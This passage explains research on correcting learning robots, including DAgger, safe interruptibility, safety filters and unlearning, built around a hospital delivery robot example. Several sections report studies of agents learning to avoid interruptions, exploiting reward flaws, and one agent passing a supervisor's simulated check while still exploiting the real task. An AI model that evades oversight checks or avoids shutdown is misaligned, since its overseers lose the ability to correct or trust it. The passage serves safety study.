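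Later work by Lyle and colleagues, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), suggests that several mechanisms contribute to plasticity loss. Combining normalisation with weight decay was highly effective at preserving plasticity in many of their tests. Weight decay could therefore both keep a robot able to learn a correction and speed up the erasure of the old habit afterwards.

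A network can keep lasting traces of early experience without losing plasticity. The speech networks that switched from German to French kept their traces of German, but learned French as well as networks trained only on French, with 93.6 per cent accuracy against 93.7. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers keep these traces because later learning builds on them, and that the higher layers are easier to overwrite.

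The hospital can test for loss of plasticity by teaching the robot new, unrelated routes. If the robot learns them at the normal speed but keeps going through the ward, loss of plasticity is an unlikely explanation. If it is slow to learn every new route, the ward habit will be difficult to correct whatever the reward.

### Evidence from robots

The robots in the experiments on primacy bias and loss of plasticity were all simulated. The experiments measured how well the robots learned the tasks researchers set them, and didn't test whether a specific bad habit survived a correction.

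*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large vision-language-action models forgot much less than small policies trained from scratch when both learned a series of tasks and kept a small store of examples from earlier ones. When a large model's performance on an old task did fall, a little further training often restored it quickly. This looks like savings in the kind of network that controls many current robots. It suggests that catastrophic forgetting is less likely to remove bad habits from these models than the older research implied.

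But the researchers hoped to preserve these skills. A habit may not come back as easily after training aimed at removing it. The separation between fast suppression and slow erasure, the recovery described by Palit and colleagues, and savings with carefully matched controls were all found in networks that process text or speech. No published study seems to have tested any of them on an unwanted behaviour in a physical robot.

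Such a test would be fairly simple to run in a simulator. Researchers could train two copies of a delivery robot on the same trips but reward only one for going through the ward. They would correct that copy until both used the corridor equally reliably, then reward both for taking the ward route and count the trips each needed to adopt it. Repeating this with different amounts of corrective training would show how much the first copy needs before it relearns the ward route no faster than the other copy learns it.

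## Correcting a robot by further teaching

Once the hospital knows about the ward route, it can try to correct the robot by showing it what to do instead. A person might label its past actions, take over its controls, or push it as it moves. Software then has to turn that correction into a change in the robot's policy, and the robot may learn something other than what the person meant.

### Labelling the situations the robot reaches

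Suppose a porter records more drives down the service corridor. These recordings contain almost nothing about what to do when the robot is already half turned towards the ward door, because a competent porter never gets into that position. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") in 2011 to fill this gap. For the delivery robot, it would work like this:

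1. Train a first policy on the porter's recorded drives.
2. Let the robot drive with that policy, mistakes included, and record every observation.
3. Ask the porter what the robot should have done at each recorded moment, and attach that action as a label.
4. Add the labelled observations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that does best in a separate test.

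The porter's labels now cover the situations that the robot's own errors lead to, including the half turn at the ward door.

This matters more on longer tasks. Suppose a robot trained only on recordings makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps while it is on the demonstrated route. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere no recording covers, and every later step is wrong too. When such mistakes are rare, the expected number of wrong steps in a task of T steps is about εT²/2. T is squared because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps left after it. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the exact calculation gives about 27 wrong steps in a 240-step trip and 99 in a 480-step trip, nearly four times as many.

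Suppose DAgger has taught the robot to recover, so that it still makes a mistake on 1 step in 1,000 but loses only five steps each time. The expected loss is 5εT, or 1.2 steps in the shorter trip and 2.4 in the longer one, so doubling the length of the trip only doubles the loss. This holds only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. If it falls down the stairs on step 10, it loses the remaining 230 steps of the shorter trip, however many labels the porter has supplied.

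Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, make the same comparison in terms of data. To match an expert, plain imitation needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length, while the number of labels DAgger needs grows only in proportion to it. They also prove a general version of the theorem behind DAgger. After N rounds, at least one of the policies has an average error, in the situations it reaches itself, of no more than

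ε_N + γ_N.

The first term is the average error over all N rounds of the best single policy in hindsight. The second is how much worse the actual series of policies did than that one. Retraining on the pooled data drives the second term towards zero, provided that the error measure is bowl-shaped, which it generally isn't for neural networks. More rounds need not reduce the first term. For example, if the ward door and the corridor door look identical to the camera, no amount of labelling will teach the robot to tell them apart.

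Pooling also preserves old examples, including bad ones. Two of the porter's forty original drives went through the ward because the lift was broken, so 5 per cent of the examples at the ward door show the robot turning in. If the porter then labels 60 more arrivals at the door "straight on", 2 per cent of the examples still show the turn. A policy that reproduces its training data would keep turning in on about 2 per cent of trips until somebody found and deleted those two recordings. Even then, the network might have suppressed the old habit without erasing it.

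DAgger also demands a lot of the expert, who must provide 240 labels for a 240-step trip. The robot has to drive past the patients' beds to collect the observations. If the expert labels the steps while the robot drives, they cannot feel how it responds to their commands. Spencer and colleagues note that this leads to late reactions and overcorrection.

### Taking over the controls

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, requires less of the expert. The expert watches the robot, takes over when it is heading into danger, steers it back to safety and returns control. Only the stretches the expert controlled go into the training data.

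The robot therefore learns mainly how to recover. Spencer and colleagues show that a policy can copy the recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the situations that require them. The delivery robot might learn to reverse out of the ward well but keep entering it.

Expert Intervention Learning also uses the parts of the drive when the person did nothing. It treats the robot's actions well before a takeover as good enough and its last few actions before the takeover as bad. The robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how bad each action a is in state s, so lower is better. Training pushes Q below a fixed threshold for the good-enough actions and above it for the bad ones. For states during a takeover, training makes Q lower for the person's action than for any alternative.

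The researchers tested this on a car one-tenth of normal size, which had to learn a sharp right turn from very poor initial settings. A policy trained by plain imitation was still colliding after 1,680 steps of human driving. With HG-DAgger, the car stopped colliding after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the person. The new method took 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the person, but its final policy steered more smoothly. The final HG-DAgger policy weaved along the track, and its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human driver's (0.0217 against 0.0114 on the researchers' scale). The new method scored 0.0135.

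Spencer and colleagues attribute the car's weaving to unbalanced data, because takeovers consist largely of sudden swerves. The car had picked up an unwanted habit from individually sensible corrections. The test used one small car on one corner, and the results on speed of learning were mixed. In simulation, the new method needed fewer steps than HG-DAgger on both counts.

The new method has a different weakness. It assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable. If a delivery robot misbehaves on the ward at night while the only nurse on duty is busy elsewhere, nobody takes over, so training counts the whole trip as good enough. The researchers say they still need to study less consistent supervisors.

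How readily the supervisor steps in also matters. In the simulated driving tests, a supervisor who took over at the slightest fault kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while one who hardly ever took over gave it too little to learn from. An intermediate threshold for taking over worked best, although a human supervisor can't set one as precisely as a simulated supervisor can.

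The 2025 Physical Intelligence system and some of the 2026 fleets learn from a mixture of takeovers and the robots' own experience. Their developers report large improvements, but these come from the whole mixture, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

Physical Intelligence's rule of marking every human action as good is risky when a takeover starts badly. If an operator reacts late and jerks the arm away from a shelf, the robot learns to copy the jerk. Expert Intervention Learning has a setting for how much of the start of each takeover to mark as bad, but Spencer and colleagues left it at zero because their driver was skilled.

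### Learning from a push

A person can correct some robots' movements by hand. Under ordinary *impedance control*, a robot arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, rather like a spring. So a person who thinks the arm is carrying a mug too high has to hold it down for the rest of the movement.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that the arm treat the push as information about what the person wants. Their arm plans a path that scores well on a short list of *features*, such as the cup's height or its distance from a laptop, rather than using a neural network to choose its movements. The score of a path ξ is θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the path, and each weight in θ sets how much one feature matters and whether more of it raises or lowers the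 score.

When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the rest of the planned path smoothly in the same direction. It takes this bent path, ξ_H, as its guess at what the person wanted, and compares it with the path the arm was following, ξ_R. It then changes the weights:

θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)],

where α sets how far a single push can move them. Finally, it plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights. For example, suppose the planned path passes through 20 points at a height of half a metre, for a total of 10, and the push bends it so that the total is 8. If α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.2, and lower paths score better from then on.

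The rule comes from a simple model of the person. The model assumes that people are exponentially more likely to push towards a path the better it scores under their true weights. It also assumes that those weights are probably close to the current estimate, θ̂. The most probable new weights are then the ones that maximise

θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α).

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the rule above.

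Ten people tried the method on a seven-jointed arm that was carrying a cup. Their three tasks were to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Each person attempted each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an ordinary impedance-controlled one, after seeing the movement they were supposed to produce. With the learning arm, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the final movement was closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale of how well the arm had understood them, they rated the learning arm 5.1 and the ordinary arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm any easier to predict.

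The conditions were favourable because the arm considered only two features at a time, its speed and the one that the person had to correct, so it had little opportunity to attribute a push to the wrong one. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic robot would have to consider more features and work out which one a push was meant to correct. They also leave open when a lesson from one task should carry over to another. Even after repeated pushes, a robot may not settle on the person's true preferences, a problem that StROL was designed to reduce.

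### When the robot misreads a correction

A robot can change only the weights of features on its list, even when the person correcting it cares about something else. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The arm has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for its distance from the table, and her push happens to lower it. The arm therefore learns to stay close to the table instead of learning to keep away from her, and she now has to correct its height as well.

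The problem remains even if the robot keeps track of its uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possible set of weights instead of relying on a single estimate. The probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so evidence against one set raises the probabilities of the others, even if all of them are wrong.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as a way of changing any feature on the list. If the person had wanted the arm nearer the table, she could have pushed it straight down, and a mostly sideways push would have wasted effort. The software works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push u. It then calculates

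β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where k is the number of independent directions in which a push can act. A high β̂ means that the push was an efficient way to change a known feature, and a low one suggests that the person had something else in mind.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two directions, so k = 2. Someone pushes with 1 unit of force downwards and 3 sideways. The squared size of this push is 10, compared with 1 for a push straight down, so β̂ is 2/18, or about 0.11. If the sideways part had been 0.3 units, β̂ would have been 2/0.18, or about 11, which is a hundred times higher.

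To decide from β̂ how much the robot should learn from a push, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people who had been told which feature to correct: the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They could then calculate β̂ with some features treated as known to the robot and others as unknown. The value of β̂ was significantly higher when the relevant feature was treated as known (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. The software uses these recordings to estimate the probability that a known feature explains a new push. It scales the change in the weights accordingly, so the robot learns as much as it would under the original rule when the probability is near 1, and hardly at all when it is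 near zero.

In the main study, 12 people corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Every participant used both the original rule and the cautious one, without being told how either worked. One of the two main measures was the difference between the feature totals of the arm's movement and those of the desired movement. When the feature was missing, the cautious rule made this difference significantly smaller (p = 0.001). When the feature was available, the two rules did not measurably differ (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported fewer problems from unintended learning with the cautious rule, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046).

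The same group reports these correction experiments again in a longer paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), so the paper is not independent confirmation. It gives fuller statistics for the study's other main measure, the total distance that the weights travelled during learning. A long path suggests that the weights were swinging back and forth between lessons. The cautious rule shortened the path when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025) and made no significant difference otherwise.

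The 2020 paper also tests the idea on complete demonstrations and finds a case where it fails. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, and the software considered three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the software high confidence in the right answer. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the software did not consider, its confidence was correctly low for every answer. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the software wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that those people cared about the laptop.

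Bobu and colleagues warn that this failure is more likely with richer models, because when a model can represent more reasons, one of them will usually fit the corrections. Only many varied corrections can rule out the wrong ones. Large neural networks are probably the hardest case. If a porter takes over at the ward door on several days when a nurse in a blue uniform happens to be standing there, the network might learn to turn away from blue uniforms and still enter the ward when the doorway is empty. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of error, but it was learning from rewards rather than takeovers.

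The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from an unusual way of pushing. If a frail patient pushes the robot awkwardly, it might ignore her even though it has the feature she cares about. When a feature really is missing, the cautious rule prevents a new mistake but doesn't correct the old one. If the delivery robot has no feature for disturbing patients, a nurse can push it away from the beds every night without any lasting effect. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could stop and ask what the person means, but did not test this.

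### Correcting one named skill

Correcting a neural network changes numbers that many behaviours depend on. Training the robot to pass the ward door may alter what it does at other doors, so the developers have to retest everything it could already do. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, call this recurring burden the "retraining tax". They propose to avoid it by freezing the networks and storing what the robot learns as separate, named skills.

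OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, runs the system. Given a few demonstrations, it splits each one wherever something important changes, such as when the gripper grips an object firmly. It then writes a *Skill Block* for each stage, with a goal, the conditions in which the block applies, a general strategy, a test for success and permitted ways to recover from failure. The block leaves out the exact path from the demonstration because the robot works out a new one for each scene. The AI model chooses a block, a planner or controller carries it out, and the AI model checks the result before choosing another. A separate memory holds written notes on past failures and repairs, which people can read and edit.

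In a delivery robot built this way, an engineer could open the block for reaching the far wards, see that its strategy takes the robot past the beds, and rewrite it. The blocks for using the lift and docking at the charger would not change.

Most of the evidence is about performance. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the system succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, matching the best trained policy in the comparison. On a harder version that changes the lighting, cameras and layout, among other things, it averaged 92.4 per cent, the highest of the methods compared.

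Smaller experiments tested the library. From three demonstrations, the system produced two new blocks, one for picking up a can and one for releasing it. These worked from three new starting positions, and again after the researchers saved and reloaded the library. From positions further away, the robot stopped when the expected result did not appear. In a pilot on two related tasks, the robot succeeded in none of six trials with a library of six blocks, and in four of six with the two new blocks added. With so few trials, the 95 per cent ranges for the success rates are wide and overlap (0 to 39 per cent and 30 to 90 per cent).

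Separate stages can also make failures easier to trace. In another set of eight attempts, all eight failed. The researchers attributed two failures to problems before motion planning, four to path consistency or calibration, and two to the closing of the gripper.

These experiments show the system gaining skills. Nie and colleagues argue that corrections also stay local, but they do not report correcting a faulty skill and then checking that the others still worked. Their argument is plausible for the stored text of the blocks, since editing one block leaves the text of the others unchanged. It is weaker for behaviour, because several blocks may rely on the same grasping network or AI model, and editing the library would not correct a bad tendency in either.

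The separation also makes the robot slower and more expensive to run than one with a single trained policy, because the AI model has to reason and look again between stages. Picking the right block also gets harder as the library grows. If engineers had to test every pair of blocks together, 10 blocks would need 45 tests and 100 would need 4,950. Nie and colleagues expect to avoid most of this work by giving each block a limited scope, but somebody has to set that scope correctly. The tests inside the blocks can also be wrong. If the test for a delivery checks only whether the linen arrived, a block that goes through the ward will pass.

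Nie and colleagues suggest recovering some of the lost speed by training a fast network on the library's successful runs and using it for familiar tasks. That network would learn the ward route if the library still contained it during training. Editing the block afterwards would not change the network, so the engineers would have to correct the habit in both places.

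## How stopping or overriding a robot changes what it learns

When a porter stops the delivery robot in the service corridor, he may want to teach it something, such as that it takes the corner by the lifts too fast. This is a *correction*, and the robot should learn from it. But he may only want the robot to stand still until someone has mopped a wet floor. This is an *override*, meant only to change what the robot does now, and learning from it can do harm. If the robot lowers its estimate of the corridor's value every time the floor is wet, it has a new reason to cut through the ward.

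A delivery robot's log shows its position, the stop and the late delivery, but not why a person stopped it, so the learning rule has to interpret every stop the same way. Some methods copy whatever the person did during a takeover. *MILE* (2025), which models how people decide to step in, describes others that train the robot to minimise interventions or give it a negative reward wherever a person intervened. But people also step in when nothing is dangerous. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes real-world training in which the operator may take over because the robot is unlikely to make any progress.

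Rewarding a robot when a person intervenes can also reinforce the mistakes that made the person step in. *Q-OIL* (2026) adds such a bonus to draw the robot's exploration towards what the person did. With a single value estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of the actions that led to the intervention. With a bonus of 1 point and a discount factor of 0.9, the action just before the intervention could gain 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The method therefore keeps two estimates. One learns from the task reward alone. The other adds the bonus but takes its values for later states from the first, which confines the bonus to the intervention itself.

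### Boxes in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so the trip earns nothing. The designers still want the robot to carry boxes in, because that job is more important.

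To work this out, treat each trip separately and ignore discounting. In the yard, the robot can carry a box, which is worth 1, or stop, which is worth 0. Going out earns nothing in itself, so its value depends on what happens in the yard. Sarsa uses the action that the robot really takes there, which is carrying half the time and stopping half the time:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

This is less than 0.6, so a Sarsa robot stays indoors, as it would whenever people stopped more than 40 per cent of its trips. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the yard, whether or not the robot took it, so it values going out at 1 and the robot still goes out.

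While the shutdowns continue, the Q-learning robot averages 0.5 a trip and would earn more by sorting. Sarsa gives the better answer if the shutdowns are a permanent part of the job. Orseau and Armstrong prefer Q-learning's answer because they regard the shutdowns as outside the task. If the warehouse puts a roof over the yard, the Q-learning robot immediately earns 1 a trip. The Sarsa robot is indoors, where it gets no evidence that the shutdowns have ended.

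The difference depends on how the log records a shutdown. In Orseau and Armstrong's first version of the example, the shutdown is part of the environment, like the rain. Any learner would then learn that attempts to fetch a box succeed only half the time, so Q-learning would also value going out at 0.5 and stay indoors. To fix this, they treat the shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own policy. The log then records that the robot stopped, so the failed trips count against stopping and the estimate for carrying stays at 1.

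The same arithmetic applies to the hospital robot. If it learns with Sarsa and porters stop it on half its corridor trips because of wet floors, it may switch to the ward. The porters would then have caused the habit the hospital wants to remove, even though every stop was sensible.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong write π for the robot's own policy and π_INT for what it does during an interruption, such as standing still. I(s) is the strength of the call to interrupt in state s, from 0 to 1, and θ limits how reliably the robot responds. The robot then takes action a with probability

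θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every pattern of interruptions and every π_INT, there is some schedule on which θ rises towards 1 while the robot's own policy comes to perform as well as the best possible policy. Both policies are judged as if no more interruptions were coming. Interruptions may slow learning, but any bias they cause must fade away.

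Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning with a table can meet this definition. The conditions are mostly those of the ordinary convergence theorem, but the robot must also be able to get from any state to any other. It has to keep exploring despite the interruptions, so that it still tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof works because carrying a box has the same reward and consequences whoever chose the action. Interruptions change how often the learner updates each entry in its table, but not the value the entry approaches.

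Sarsa fails the test, but a small change fixes it. In each update, the learner replaces the action the robot actually took next with one drawn from the robot's own policy. In the yard, that policy would carry a box, so going out is again worth 1.

The exploration condition means the robot cannot always obey. If a person stopped it every time it reached a certain door and it always obeyed, it would never find out what else it could do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ, the probability that the robot obeys a stop, approach 1 slowly. On the nth visit to a state, the robot might explore with probability 1/√n and have θ = 1 − 1/√n. Even if someone tries to stop it on every visit, the chance of an exploratory action going ahead is 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which is enough for endless exploration. But the robot would ignore one stop in ten around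 its hundredth visit, and one in a hundred around its ten-thousandth.

No hospital would accept a stop button that doesn't work every time. But the schedule is for the worst case, in which somebody tries to stop the robot on every visit to the corridor. If porters stop it on only some visits, the robot can explore on the others, and the button can always work.

The theorem also assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward. If the reward doesn't account for the patients, a safely interruptible robot will keep heading for the ward however often the nurses turn it back, because the theorem guarantees that their interventions have no lasting effect. This guarantee is useful for overriding the robot but not for correcting it, so a nurse who wants to teach it needs another method, such as changing the reward or providing a labelled example.

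### Which learners adapt to overrides

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the theory on small neural networks. Their simulated agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal. If it takes the direct path, it has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted and held in place until the run ends. It can avoid this by taking a longer path. As the theory predicts, A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to take the longer path, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, took the direct one. The researchers trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

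They had to make two adjustments to get this result. They changed Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the agent actually took during an interruption, rather than the one its network had proposed. They also switched off *multi-step returns*, a common technique in which each update adds up the rewards from several real steps before relying on an estimate. In the warehouse example, a two-step target for going out would include whatever the robot earned in the yard, which averages 0.5, so even Q-learning would keep the robot indoors. In the same way, a stop could lower the scores that Amin and colleagues' advantage calculation gives to the actions just before it.

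*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference isn't quite one between on-policy and off-policy learning, as Leike and colleagues described it. In Langlois and Everitt's model, the robot's action comes from a distribution P_A(a | π, s), which may depend on its whole policy. The model covers human stops, safety filters and worn motors. They compare two versions of Sarsa, both on-policy. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the robot's own policy and ends up with the same values as Q-learning, so it ignores the modifications. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the robot actually took. If it converges, which is not certain, it accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. That is why the Sarsa robot in the warehouse avoids the yard but, if someone put it there, would still try to carry a box.

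*Evolution strategies*, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn more total reward, adapt most completely. Langlois and Everitt compared all four methods on a task that an agent could do either in a simulation or for real. Both versions had a reward flaw the agent could exploit. In the real task, the agent earned 2 points for doing it properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulation, it earned 0 and 1. When an agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent lost 3 points.

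In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit it, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. Empirical Sarsa learned to exploit the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies learned a policy that passed the supervisor's check and still exploited the real task. Langlois and Everitt write that the first two methods are arguably the best choice, although they earned less reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. A hospital might prefer a robot that openly tries to enter the ward every day over one that has learned to enter only when no nurse is near.

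Ignoring modifications can also be a mistake. If a worn wheel makes the delivery robot drift to the left, the robot should learn to compensate. Langlois and Everitt found that the methods that ignored interruptions also failed to avoid a drink that scrambled the agent's later moves. They point out that designers can often choose how the agent responds to a modification by choosing which action to record. If the log shows the action the robot took, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it shows the action the policy proposed, Q-learning treats the modification as part of how the world works and adapts to it. When a porter stops the robot, the hospital should therefore record the stop, but when the wheel is worn, it should record the policy's command.

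Like the convergence theorems, these guarantees apply to learners that store what they learn in tables, and they describe behaviour in the limit, as experience grows without bound. Many current robots instead use neural networks that learn on-policy or by imitation. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made safely interruptible as easily.

Copying can produce the same bias without any value estimates. Suppose a fleet copies only its successful runs. Half of the runs use the corridor, and porters stop half of those, which then count as failures. If all the other runs succeed, a third of the successful runs used the corridor. If each new policy reproduces the corridor's share of the successful runs, and porters keep stopping half of the corridor runs, that share falls to a fifth in the next round and a ninth in the round after. In the 96-robot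 fleet, the extra training on successes that resemble a failure might slow or prevent this decline.

### Overrides on other robots

Overriding one robot can also change what another robot learns. Suppose two delivery robots each earn a point when they choose the same lift and nothing otherwise. The second robot always chooses lift A, but staff redirect it to lift B on 60 per cent of trips. If the first robot records only its own choices, it learns that lift A earns 0.4 points on average and lift B earns 0.6. It switches to lift B, even though it uses Q-learning and nobody has redirected it.

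*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar game to show that making each robot safely interruptible separately isn't enough. When several robots learn together, the best policy for one depends on the others, so the paper replaces the original definition with a condition on each update. Given the current estimates, the state and the action recorded in an entry, the probabilities of the next estimates must not depend on θ. The robots must also keep exploring.

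Robots that record each other's actions as well as their own can meet this condition with Q-learning, because their table of learned values has separate entries for "both took lift A" and "one took each lift". But the table grows very quickly with the number of robots. Robots that record only their own actions can meet the condition if they receive a signal after each step showing whether any robot was interrupted, and they discard the steps with interruptions.

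Discarding data can introduce its own bias. The proof assumes that the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on how the action turns out. A porter who stops the robot only after it starts to skid breaks this assumption. If the robot skids on one trip in ten and the system discards every step in which it skids, the remaining data will contain no skids.

### Safety filters

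A *safety filter* is an automatic override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a process that monitors the actions an agent proposes and changes them when necessary to prevent later failures. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves all safe actions unchanged.

Orseau and Armstrong keep overrides out of the task, but Oh and colleagues treat the filter that overrides the robot as part of its environment, so the robot learns to work with it. They prove that if the filter is perfect and unchanging, a learner that would converge without it also converges with it. When run through the same filter, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment then earns as much as the best policy that never causes a failure. In five training runs on each of two tasks with a simulated car, a filter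 that checked each action by simulating its consequences allowed no violations, and the car earned at least as much reward as cars trained without a filter.

A policy trained without its safety filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks, which makes the robot's movement jerky. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that including the filter in training reduced this problem and improved final performance. *FAITH* (2026) trains an on-policy network with the filter active and no safety term in the reward, so that the network adapts to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in deployment.

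The reason is easy to see from the definition. Let φ(s, a) be the action that comes out of the filter when the policy proposes a in state s. An unsafe action and its safe replacement then lead to the same movement and the same reward, so

Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a)).

Training does not favour a safe proposal over a dangerous one that the filter makes harmless, so the policy may still propose dangerous actions. The safety guarantee covers only the policy and the filter together.

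*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested what happens when agents learn with a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions from their options, and then lose it. Across six simulated tasks, agents that kept the shield never broke the safety rules. Agents that lost it suddenly after 1,000 runs averaged 502 violations after learning, compared with 1,023 for agents that never had one. When the researchers instead applied the shield less and less often, the average was 5. Gradual removal lets an agent experience the penalties for dangerous actions while the shield still prevents most of them. It still led to 27 violations during learning, which were harmless in a simulation but might not be on a hospital ward.

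Fading also relies on a reward that penalises the harm, and the hospital's original reward only counts steps. Suppose the hospital keeps that reward and fits a filter that changes "turn into the ward" to "go straight on". Before the filter, the robot's estimates were −180 for the ward and −240 for the corridor. What happens to the habit depends on the log:

- If the log shows the executed action, the robot never records another turn into the ward. In a table, the estimate stays at −180 for as long as the filter is there, and the robot turns in at the first opportunity after someone removes it. In a neural network, other training might change the estimate.
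- If the log shows the proposed action, turning in now appears to take 240 steps. The estimate falls to −240, level with going straight on. After the filter goes, a single trip through the ward would start to raise it again.
- If the system also subtracts 10 points whenever the filter acts, proposing the turn is worth −250, and the robot learns to go straight on by itself. The penalty turns the override into a correction.

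*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a penalty of this kind gave the best results of the recording methods it compared. Recording the safe action improved results with filters that adjust an action slightly, but worsened them with filters that replace it. In the hospital, however, removing the filter also removes the penalty, and once the robot explores the ward, it still earns 60 points more by going that way.

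The hospital therefore also has to change the reward to penalise disturbing patients. But while the filter keeps the robot out of the ward, the robot never experiences the new penalty. An off-policy learner could still learn about the penalty if the hospital had kept recordings of the robot's old trips through the ward and rescored them under the new reward.

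## Unlearning: removing an experience and removing a behaviour

Suppose a nurse spent a month steering the delivery robot through the ward. She has since left her job and asked the hospital to remove whatever the robot learned from her. The hospital also wants the robot to stop going through the ward. People call both requests *unlearning*, but a method that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

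Removing an experience, such as the nurse's correction, means giving the robot the policy it would have now if that experience had never happened. This is called the *counterfactual policy*. Removing a behaviour means the robot stops doing it, whatever its source.

Suppose the robot now goes through the ward on 90 per cent of its trips. Without the nurse it would have done so on 70 per cent, because the reward favours the shorter route. If the hospital removes the effect of her corrections completely, the figure falls to 70 per cent and the robot still drives past the patients' beds. If the hospital instead trains the robot until it always takes the corridor, the figure falls to zero. That is 70 points from what it would have been without her, compared with 20 points before the training. The robot may also keep other things she taught it, such as waiting on the left of a doorway.

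### A robot that never met one of its teachers

Deleting the nurse's corrections and retraining on the rest would leave some of her influence in the data, because other people were correcting a robot she had already influenced. For example, a porter may have kept steering the robot back out of the ward partly because she had taught it to go in. Without her, he would have given different corrections. To find the policy the robot would have learned without her, the hospital would have to ask everyone else to repeat weeks of corrections on a robot she had never corrected.

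*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using programs in place of people. In the first simulated task, a robot picks up an object, passes through a low or a high gap in a wall, and puts it down in a goal area. In the second, an arm with three joints carries an object over a block and onto a shelf. Each scripted user has fixed preferences about the route (which gap to use, or whether the elbow should point up or down), the final position and the speed.

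The robot first learns from 200 demonstrations. Three users then take turns, with four sessions each. In each session, one user watches ten runs and steps in when the robot does something they dislike. The robot then trains for 200 steps. Half of each batch of training examples comes from the new session, a quarter from earlier sessions in the replay buffer, and a quarter from the original demonstrations. The researchers compute the counterfactual policy by rerunning the whole history without one user, keeping the random numbers the same for the other users' sessions.

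They compare two policies by giving them the same 1,000 situations and averaging the difference between their actions. Training is partly random, so two reruns of the same history produce slightly different policies. The size of that difference is the *noise floor*. A removal method that produces a policy about one noise floor from the counterfactual policy has done as well as anyone could expect.

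### Why the order of training matters

One method, *replay*, worked when users corrected the robot by taking over its controls, as in HG-DAgger. It starts from the copy of the policy saved just before the removed user's first session, then repeats every later session except that user's, in the original order. Replay ended 0.91 noise floors from the counterfactual policy on the delivery task, and 0.90 on the arm, using a stricter floor that accounts for the sessions replay does not have to repeat. *One-pass retraining*, which mixes the same remaining corrections and trains on them all at once, ended 1.30 noise floors away on the delivery task.

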